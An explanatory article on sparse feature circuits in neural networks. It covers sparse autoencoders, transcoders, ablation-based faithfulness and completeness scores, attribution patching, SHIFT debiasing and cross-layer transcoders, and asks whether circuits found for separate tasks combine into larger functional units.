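# Sparse feature circuits in neural networks, and whether discovered circuits combine into larger functional units

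## What is a sparse feature circuit, and what would it mean for circuits to combine?

A sparse feature circuit is a small graph that explains one behaviour of a neural network. The nodes are mostly features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that ideally have one readable meaning each, such as "the subject of this sentence is plural". The edges are causal influences of one node on another. Such graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its outputs. Researchers usually find circuits one behaviour at a time, and it is unclear whether circuits for simple behaviours can be combined to explain complicated ones.

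### The network as a sum and as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Every layer adds something to that vector. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately, by way of thousands of small units called neurons. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. For layer i:

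rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + attentionᵢ + MLPᵢ

After the last layer the model converts the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Because the layers only add, an early contribution stays in the sum until some later layer cancels it. A head in layer 2 can therefore affect a head in layer 9 directly, not only through the layers between them. In the network's computation graph, an edge runs from each unit to every later unit that can receive its output. The nodes are often components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with between 234 and 1,188 components, but well over 200,000 nodes if each MLP neuron counts as one.

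A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that causes a given behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". They traced the answer "Mary" to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

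### Why features rather than neurons

A whole attention head is a coarse unit, and it may do different things in different sentences. Single neurons are finer, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can store more than two features in it if their directions overlap slightly. In one experiment, a tiny network had only two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it began to store the others as well, in overlapping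 directions. This overlap causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours.

However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that feature directions can be at right angles to one another but rotated relative to the neurons, so that each neuron still responds to several features. Either way, it makes more sense to look for directions than for neurons.

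A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for this. It is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation of the main model from only a few of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is an activation vector, for instance the output of one MLP block at one token. Each vᵢ is a feature, a fixed direction of length one. fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on this input, and it is zero for almost all features. The bias b is a constant vector, and the error ε(x) is the part of x that the dictionary fails to rebuild. At the word "parents", x might be 4.1 times a "plural noun" direction plus 2.3 times a "family member" direction, plus b and ε(x). Training penalises both the size of the error and the total activity of the features, and the second penalty keeps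 the number of active features small. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small research model, with 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. The equation is exact once it includes the error, so they could substitute the right-hand side for x inside the model and treat every feature activation and error term as a node in the computation graph. They then kept only the nodes and edges with a large estimated effect on the output, which together form a sparse feature circuit. The error nodes deserve some suspicion because they held 1–15% of the variance in the activations, nobody can interpret them, and removing the ones in the residual stream badly hurt the model's performance.

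On subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents"), fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Later work narrowed that gap. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger open model from Meta, using a better method for scoring importance and measuring neurons inside the MLP block, before it mixes their activity into its output. About 200 neurons then gave a nearly perfect circuit, roughly as small as one made of SAE features. The case for features now rests less on the size of the circuits than on how readable the nodes are. In the tests by Marks and colleagues, human raters found features significantly easier to interpret than neurons, though those neurons were not measured inside the MLP block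 either.

### How researchers score a circuit

To find out whether a circuit does what its discoverers believe, researchers switch off other parts of the model and watch the output. This is called ablation, and there are three common kinds. Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on a different input.

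Zero is the simplest choice but often a poor one. Later layers may depend on a unit's usual average, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) repeats the warning that zeros can push a model so far from its normal range that it breaks even when the ablated nodes were unimportant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the sentence's grammar but removed the information that one name was repeated. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-scored the same circuit and found lower scores with resample ablation than with mean ablation. The scores also changed when edges were ablated instead of nodes. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation produced it.

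The main score is faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here, m is a measure of the behaviour averaged over many examples, commonly the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. Suppose the logit of "are" exceeds that of "is" by an average of 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 in the fully ablated model, and 3.3 with only a 60-feature circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out nodes that push towards the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found heads that do this in GPT-2 small.

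To test completeness, the researchers ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. If the rest of the model in the example still favours "are" by 0.85, the same formula gives 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1, close to the ideal of 0. A circuit can score well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical routes to an answer, each sufficient on its own. A circuit containing only one route is perfectly faithful, but ablating it changes nothing, because the other route still produces the answer.

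Their own standard is stricter than a single ablation. Removing any subset of the circuit should hurt the isolated circuit and the full model equally. Their circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, which is a good faithfulness score. Yet a targeted search found subsets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart. There are too many subsets to check them all, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) follows the simpler practice of removing the whole circuit at once.

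A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary nodes. Minimality conflicts with faithfulness, which rises quickly as a circuit grows but reaches 1 only after many minor edges are included, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes. Researchers therefore tend to accept a faithfulness score somewhat below 1. This is reasonable for one circuit, but it matters when combining circuits, because a node that contributes little to either of two tasks may be necessary for the task that combines them.

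Researchers compare two circuits by counting the nodes they share. Intersection over union, or the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared nodes by the number that occur in either circuit. If one circuit has 100 nodes, another has 40, and they share 30, the result is 30 / 110, or 0.27. Intersection over minimum divides by the size of the smaller circuit instead, which gives 30 / 40, or 0.75. Depending on the measure, the same two circuits can look mostly separate, or the smaller can look mostly contained in the larger. A high score on either measure does not establish that two tasks share a method. Li and Subramani warn that both tasks may simply rely on components that every task needs.

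### Three things "circuits compose" can mean

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) explain why it matters whether circuits share parts. In the most pessimistic case, a model handles every task in its own way, and a complete collection of circuits would help analysts no more than the full model does. But if a modest number of parts recur across tasks, analysts could build a library of them instead of studying each new behaviour from scratch.

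The claim that circuits compose can mean more than one thing, though, and an example helps separate the meanings. One task is to reverse a string, so that A B C becomes C B A. Another is to repeat it, which gives A B C A B C. The compound task is to repeat the reversed string, which gives C B A C B A. Suppose researchers have a circuit for each of the three tasks, all from the same model.

The merge test keeps the union of the reverse and repeat circuits and ablates everything else. The weak form requires the union to still reverse and repeat, while the strong form requires it to do something neither circuit can do alone, such as the compound task. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, ran merges of this kind on a small transformer trained on string operations, using individual neuron activations as nodes instead of features. Their union of the repeat and reverse circuits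 reached 78% accuracy on "echo", which writes the last symbol once more (A B C C), although neither circuit could do that task alone. Hardly anybody would predict this new ability from the two circuits. Other merges weakened existing abilities. The reverse circuit reversed strings with up to 96% accuracy, but its union with the circuit for swapping the first and last symbols reached only 45%. According to *CircuitTree* (2026), earlier work rarely merged more than a handful of circuits and mostly checked only the weak form.

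In the joint-intervention test, researchers keep the whole model and change two sets of features inside it. On a prompt for the compound task, ablating the features for reversal should leave A B C A B C, and ablating the features for repetition should leave C B A. Researchers then check whether ablating both sets gives A B C, as these two results predict. When the outcome is a numerical score, the simplest prediction is that the effects add. If one change lowers the score by 1.0 and the other by 0.5, the two together should lower it by 1.5.

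Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, give an example using SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They prompted the model for the capital of China. Replacing the China features with Nigeria features changed the answer to "Abuja", replacing the capital features with language features changed it to "Chinese", and doing both changed it to "English", Nigeria's official language. Practical edits rely on this kind of behaviour. An engineer who deletes twenty features because each has an unwanted effect when tested alone is assuming that the effects add up.

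The containment test checks, without merging any circuits, whether the circuit for the compound task includes the nodes of the reverse circuit and of the repeat circuit. It also shows which nodes appear only in the compound circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to write steps of formal proofs. A simple task was to prove "p and q" from proofs of p and q. A compound task was to prove "(p and q) or r", which takes the same step inside a larger proof. Some nodes, which they call "bridge" nodes, were in the compound circuits but not in the circuits for the simple tasks. In a model with most of its weights fixed at zero, ablating the bridge nodes lowered accuracy on compound proofs but had little effect on simple ones.

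None of the three tests can replace another. A model might learn to repeat reversed strings using features that it uses for nothing else. The union of the reverse and repeat circuits would still do both simple tasks and pass the weak merge test, but the compound circuit would contain neither of them. In another model, the compound circuit may contain both circuits along with bridge nodes that pass the reversed string to the repetition step. The union lacks those bridge nodes, so it fails at the compound task even though the circuits pass the containment test. The union may also fail at reversal. When researchers tested the reverse circuit alone, they held the repeat nodes at their average values. In the union those nodes are active again, and their output can interfere with reversal.

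The merge test and the joint-intervention test can give different results when a model has two routes for the same job. Suppose the model can write symbols to its output by either of two routes, and the search happened to put one in the reverse circuit and the other in the repeat circuit. The union of the two circuits works well. Ablating either route alone has no effect, so we would expect ablating both to have none, but it stops the model from writing anything. Real models contain such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job.

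Success with joint interventions does not imply that a merge would work. A few features may act as switches that select reversal or repetition, and flipping two switches may have exactly the predicted effect. But if the rest of the model were ablated, nothing would be left to move the symbols. Deng and colleagues found their feature sets by looking for features active on the same tokens, and the steering experiments changed those sets inside an otherwise working model. The answer "English" is therefore evidence that the two changes combine, but it does not show whether the two sets could produce any answer without the rest of the model.

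## How is a circuit of sparse features found and tested?

Marks and colleagues first posted the standard method for finding sparse feature circuits in 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The method needs a model, SAEs for that model, a set of example inputs, and a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. It scores every feature by its effect on the metric, discards those with low scores, and then does the same for the connections between the remaining features. Later work has mostly tried to make the scoring less compute-intensive or more accurate.

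### Putting the features into the model

Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. One SAE covers the token embeddings, and each layer has three, for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream. They trained each SAE on about 2 billion tokens of text. Researchers can then write each activation x as a sum of features, a bias and an error term, which lets them change each feature separately.

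The error term equals x minus the SAE's reconstruction of x. If the software recomputes the error when calculating a feature's effect, raising the feature raises the reconstruction and lowers the error by the same amount. These changes cancel, so every feature seems to have no effect. Marks and colleagues therefore hold the error constant when calculating each feature's effect.

The examples usually come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (the clean input) and "The teachers" (the patch input). A suitable metric for this pair is

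m = log P("are") − log P("is")

which is negative when the model favours "is" and positive when it favours "are". For text that has no natural counterpart, the method uses single inputs and estimates what would happen if a feature's activation were zero.

### Estimating the effect of one node

A node's indirect effect is the change in the metric when that node alone takes its value from the patch input:

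IE(a) = m(x_clean | a ← a_patch) − m(x_clean)

Here a is the node's activation and a_patch is its value on "The teachers". To measure the effect exactly, researchers run the model on "The teacher", replace this one activation with a_patch, and let the later layers compute as usual.

An exact measurement takes one run of the model for every node and every example, which is too slow for SAE features. When Li and Subramani applied the method with newer SAEs, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example had different activations on the two inputs, and each of them could have mattered. Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by assuming that the metric responds to each node in a straight line:

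IE_atp(a) = (slope of m with respect to a, at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, calculates the slopes for all nodes at once, so two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to score every node in the model on one pair.

The slope at the clean input can be misleading if the response is curved. Integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a network's output to its inputs, averages the slope over several points between the two values. Marks and colleagues use ten:

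IE_ig(a) = (1/10) × Σₖ (slope of m with respect to a, at aₖ) × (a_patch − a_clean)

where aₖ = a_patch + (k/10)(a_clean − a_patch), for k = 0 to 9. Their printed formula lacks the factor 1/10, without which the scores would be ten times too large. Arora and colleagues include it when they restate the method.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "plural noun" feature has activation a = 0 on the clean input, "The teacher", and a = 4 on "The teachers". On the clean input, the metric depends on this feature as m = −2 + 0.2a + 0.1a². Forcing the activation to 4 raises the metric from −2.0 to 0.4, so the exact indirect effect is 2.4. The slope is 0.2 + 0.2a. Attribution patching uses the slope at the clean value, 0.2, and estimates the effect as 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, a third of the true value. Integrated gradients averages ten slopes, which run from 1.0 down to 0.28. Their average is 0.64, so the estimate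 is 0.64 × 4 = 2.56, which is slightly too high but much closer.

### Where the cheap estimate fails

Marks and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms, but it underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients corrected much of this, so they used it for their main experiments.

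In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) repeat two explanations for attribution patching's failures from Neel Nanda, who proposed the method. First, vectors in the residual stream are large, and the model rescales them before each layer uses them, so the effect of a big change is far from proportional. Second, the first MLP block of GPT-2 small acts as an extension of the token embedding, and linear estimates are unstable there. On the task with Mary and John, the paper reports a correlation of only 0.006 between attribution patching and the exact effects for the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large. This figure is for whole MLP blocks, so it does not carry over directly to SAE features.

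The same weakness affects searches that score edges between components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 such edges. Circuits from plain attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because the method gave too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which is essential for this task.

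The remedy proposed there is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Let z and z′ be the token embeddings of the clean and the corrupted sentence, and let z_u and z′_u be the outputs of component u on each. The score of an edge from u to v is

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) × (1/5) × Σₖ (slope of the loss with respect to v's input, at z′ + (k/5)(z − z′))

for k = 1 to 5. The loss is the metric with its sign reversed. EAP-IG thus blends the two sentences at the input and lets all later activations follow, so one backward pass per step serves every edge. Marks and colleagues instead move each node's own activation between its two values. They cannot do this at the same time for two nodes when one depends on the other, so the cost grows with the depth of the model. The two approaches produced circuits of similar quality.

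Better estimates do not guarantee a good circuit. On the task with Mary and John, circuits from both plain attribution patching and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact effects quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer to the exact ones on other tasks either, but it ranked the few most important edges more accurately.

### From scores to a graph

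After scoring, the method keeps every node whose effect is larger than a threshold, whatever its sign. The circuit can therefore include features that push the model towards the wrong verb. It then scores the edges between these nodes by multiplying slopes along the connection. For an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d:

IE(u → d) ≈ (slope of m with respect to d) × (slope of d with respect to u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

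If u rises by 4 between the two inputs, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises the metric by 0.6, the edge from u to d scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2.

Part of the influence between the residual streams of neighbouring layers may travel through an attention or MLP node that has its own edges in the graph. The method subtracts this part from the direct edge so that the graph does not count it twice. For example, if 0.2 of the slope of 0.5 comes from influence through such a node, the direct edge scores 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 4 = 0.72.

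The scores so far are for single examples, but a circuit should describe a whole task. If all sentences follow one template, so that the third word always plays the same role, Marks and colleagues average each score over the examples and keep positions separate. A "plural" feature then counts as two nodes if it appears at both the subject and the verb. For ordinary text, they sum a feature's effects over all positions, then average over examples, so each feature counts as one node.

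Averaging effects over examples favours features that matter in most of them. A feature with an effect of 1.0 in one sentence out of twenty, and none in the rest, averages 0.05 and falls below a threshold of 0.1. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel. A circuit found this way may therefore leave out features that are decisive for some examples. A compound task may depend on a kind of input that was rare in the original examples.

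### The subject-verb agreement study

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence, and searched for a separate circuit for each.

| Structure | Example input | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | "are" over "is" |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | "like" over "likes" |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | "does" over "do" |
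| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | "have" over "has" |

Varying the node threshold produced circuits of many sizes, and their faithfulness was then measured on held-out sentences with mean ablation. The evaluation started at layer 2, counting from layer 0. Nodes in the earliest layers typically handle specific words, and the held-out sentences contained different words, so there was little reason to expect those nodes to carry over. The scores therefore cover only the last four of the six layers and do not measure how the circuit first recognises a noun.

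The contrast between fewer than 100 feature nodes and about 1,500 neurons holds within these limits, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later obtained the same figures with the same SAEs. The contrast was even larger for completeness, since ablating a few features removed the model's ability to choose the right verb, while removing it by ablating neurons took hundreds of them. However, the gap depends heavily on counting each coordinate of a block's output as a neuron. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons inside the MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates.

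The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand was much less faithful than these results suggest. To keep the labelling manageable, they set a high threshold of 0.1 for agreement across a relative clause. This left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, so their account of the mechanism is based on a circuit that reproduces about a fifth of the model's behaviour. That is surprisingly low, since fewer than 100 nodes are supposed to explain most of the behaviour. The main result is an average over four structures, and this one may be well below it, but Marks and colleagues do not explain the gap.

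In this circuit, some features in the embeddings and MLP blocks detect whether the subject is singular or plural. These features directly promote verbs of the matching form along one pathway. In the other pathway, features that detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the subject's number to the end of the clause or phrase, where the model must choose the verb. This algorithm is plausible, but nobody can tell from a faithfulness of 0.21 whether the unexplained four-fifths comes from the same algorithm in weaker features or from something else.

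The study also found early evidence that circuits share parts. The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared over 85% of their features, including many that detect the start of either kind of phrase. Pythia-70M seems to handle the two structures in mostly the same way. These two circuits overlapped less with the circuits for simple agreement and agreement within a relative clause, but still shared many number detectors and verb promoters with them.

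These comparisons have weaknesses. Marks and colleagues do not state whether 85% is a share of the union of the two circuits or of one of them. They also used a threshold of 0.2 for the two circuits with less overlap and 0.1 for the others, which could explain part of the difference. Most importantly, the two similar circuits solve nearly the same problem, in which the model must ignore a phrase between subject and verb. Finding this much overlap between tasks that look different would be more informative.

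### What the error nodes carry

The search treats each SAE's error at each token as a single node, but the error is a whole vector and may carry many pieces of information that a better dictionary would split into separate features. Counting it as one node makes feature circuits look smaller than they are, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that an error node cannot be compared fairly with a neuron.

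Removing the residual stream's error nodes did the most damage and limited how faithful even a large circuit could be. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same pattern.

Differences in SAE quality may explain this. When Marks and colleagues replaced one layer's residual stream with its SAE reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. The increase was 0.06 to 0.15 for an MLP output and 0.01 to 0.05 for an attention output. The residual stream carries everything earlier layers computed, so whatever its SAE misses is lost to all later layers. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better.

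Error nodes make circuits harder to compare or merge. Two circuits can both contain the error node for layer 3 at the last token, which would count as overlap in a tally of shared nodes. But one circuit may use information about grammatical number from that vector, while the other uses a person's name. The shared node would then indicate that the dictionary is missing features, not that the circuits share a mechanism.

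### SHIFT: editing a classifier through its circuit

Faithfulness and completeness only test whether a circuit matches the model. Marks and colleagues also used a technique called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) to test whether a circuit is useful. SHIFT removes an unwanted cue from a classifier and needs no training data in which the cue and the correct answer disagree.

Researchers trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell the biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender perfectly predicted profession. The researchers then found the 67-feature circuit behind the classifier's accuracy. A person examined each feature by reading the texts that activated it most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed when it was ablated. One feature, for instance,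 responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband". The person judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, and the researchers set those to zero.

The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

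| Method | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining the classifier | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ablating the 55 features most tied to gender on balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen in the same way | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

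The person who chose the 55 features never saw the balanced data, but their choice matched the profession accuracy achieved by using that data to select features. This is good evidence that the labels people give to features are at least partly accurate. Choosing features this way also depends on people being able to interpret them. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters gave features from this circuit an average interpretability score of 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.

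SHIFT also shows that researchers can remove dozens of features together and get roughly the result they want. Marks and colleagues did not compare the combined effect with the sum of the 55 features' separate effects, so SHIFT is not a full test of joint intervention.

The results are weaker on larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two of Google's open models. On Gemma 2 2B, SHIFT without retraining raised profession accuracy only from 69.6% to 72.8%, and worst-group accuracy from 4.1% to 43.7%. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised profession accuracy from 70.8% to 77.1%. With retraining, profession accuracy reached 94.2% on the 2B model and 96.0% on the 9B model. But a sparse linear classifier trained directly on SAE features, with the irrelevant ones set to zero, reached 90.5% and 95.0% without a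 circuit search. On these models, most of the benefit seems to come from readable features and a retrained classifier rather than from the circuit.

### Circuits for behaviours that nobody chose

In all these experiments, a researcher picks the behaviour first. Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that finds behaviours automatically in ordinary text. It collects cases where Pythia-70M predicts the next token correctly and with high confidence, excluding cases where the model could simply repeat a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. It then groups the remaining cases by the model's activations, estimated effects or gradients, because cases in the same group probably rely on similar computations. For each group, the pipeline runs the usual search, using zero ablation and taking the probability of the correct next token as the metric. This produced circuits for thousands of groups.

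In one published example, parts of a mechanism combine inside a single circuit that continues numbered lists, such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter". Some of the circuit's features are narrow and detect one particular repeated pattern, for example a word that was followed by "3" earlier in the text. Others are general and promote the next item in a sequence. Both kinds feed a feature in the last layer that turns a "3" in such a list into a "4".

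In the other group, the model predicts "to" before a verb. The circuit for this seemingly single behaviour contains two mechanisms. One responds to words that "to" can directly follow, such as "excited" in "They were excited to", and the other responds to objects that can come before "to", such as "us" in "They asked us to". The mechanisms stay partly separate until the last layer, where both affect the output. A search may therefore return two mechanisms as one circuit, and a researcher who later merges that circuit with another may be combining more mechanisms than the labels suggest.

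Marks and colleagues checked these circuits only by inspection, and they describe evaluating the groups and their circuits as an open problem. The pipeline can search for circuits on a large scale, but there is no measure of how many of the thousands it found are faithful.

### Faster and larger searches

The original experiments used a very small model, and Marks and colleagues saw training SAEs as the main obstacle to using larger ones. Public collections of SAEs have since removed much of that obstacle, and researchers have searched for feature circuits in Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The amount of computation needed for scoring now matters more.

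Relevance patching (RelP), introduced by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, reduces the error of attribution patching by changing its single backward pass. It treats certain quantities as constants during that pass, including the attention weights and the factor by which the model rescales each vector. This makes the model behave more like a linear one around the given input and produces less noisy scores. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP scores had a correlation of 0.956 with exact effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. On the feature circuits of Pythia-70M, RelP needed only one backward pass to match the faithfulness of ten-step integrated gradients. RelP scores still estimate the effects of interventions, so the resulting circuits can be interpreted in the same way as before.

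CircuitLasso, the method of Yin and colleagues, departs further from the original. It does without interventions and backward passes during the search. It records feature activations on many inputs and then uses regression to predict each feature in a later layer from the features in an earlier one. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ hold the activations of the earlier and later features over all inputs, it looks for the matrix A that minimises

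‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises the total size of the entries in A, which drives most of them to zero. Each nonzero entry becomes an edge.

In the professor and nurse experiment, CircuitLasso took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M, and SHIFT took 257.6. On Gemma 2 9B, they took 107.4 and 908.4 seconds. CircuitLasso was also slightly more accurate than SHIFT on all three models. However, the two methods did different amounts of work, because here CircuitLasso only selected features in a single layer that predicted the profession, which amounts to training a sparse linear classifier. Yin and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of usefulness, not as a test of multilayer circuits.

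The accuracy of the graphs from CircuitLasso and EAP-IG was tested on 16 small transformers with known circuits and on the task with Mary and John. The nodes in this test were parts of the model itself, not SAE features. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors per circuit, counting both missing and superfluous edges, while EAP-IG averaged 2.98 but took three times as long. On the 16 small transformers, CircuitLasso found an average of only 40% of the real edges and EAP-IG only 49%.

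For SAE features, the main evidence is a case study on GPT-2 small, using sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The circuits were about as faithful as those from the method of Marks and colleagues. But the behaviour itself was weak. The classifier on top of the features was right on 72.8% of test sentences, and a version whose penalty had pushed almost all weights to zero was still right on 69.1%. Some of the edges are also doubtful, such as one from a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and attribute it to sentences containing both, such as "He said that himself was hungry".

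They warn against reading edge weights as exact causal effects, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a general reason why. Scores computed only from observed activations can rank features, but they do not determine how much an intervention changes the output. Suppose two features always have the same activation in the data. Each unit of the first could raise the metric by 2 while the second does nothing, or each could raise it by 1. Both accounts fit the data perfectly. If both features have activation 1, ablating the pair lowers the metric by 2 under either account, but ablating the first alone lowers it by 2 under the first account and by 1 under the second. A merged circuit may well activate one feature without the other, and regression on the original data cannot predict the effect.

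## How do attribution graphs trace features, and can graphs from separate prompts be joined?

Knowing that one SAE feature affects another does not explain how the model computes the effect. If an MLP block lies between them, the influence passes through thousands of neurons whose responses change with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature. An intervention on one sentence can show that this link matters there, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether Polish surnames sometimes have none. Averaging over many sentences gives the link's typical strength but does not explain any single case.

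SAEs therefore describe what goes into an MLP block and what comes out, but not the step in between. A transcoder imitates that step with a wide layer of features, only a few of which are active at once:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

MLP(x) ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + c

Here x is the block's input and zᵢ is the activation of feature i. The encoder vector eᵢ determines which inputs activate the feature, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what the feature adds to the output. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are constants. Training uses the same two penalties as an SAE but measures error against the block's real output.

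Through the residual stream, an earlier feature s contributes to a later feature t at the same token by

contribution(s → t) = z_s × (d_s · e_t)

The activation z_s depends on the prompt, but the product d_s · e_t is fixed once the transcoders are trained. In a made-up example where the product is 0.4, the surname feature contributes 1.2 when its activation is 3 and 0.2 when it is 0.5. The product describes the link between the two features on every input, a description SAEs cannot provide.

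Comparing a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token works in the same way. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could label it as a surname feature without looking at any sentences. They also compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. Transcoder features therefore seem as interpretable as SAE features, though this comparison doesn't show whether they are much more than neurons in another form.

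### Replacing every MLP block

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

where a_k holds the activations of the features in layer k and W_{k→ℓ} holds their decoder vectors for layer ℓ. The purpose is to avoid long chains of near-duplicates. Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer needs a new feature every time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder represented them all with features in layer 1.

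Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%. When transcoder features replaced all MLP blocks in the research model, its most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

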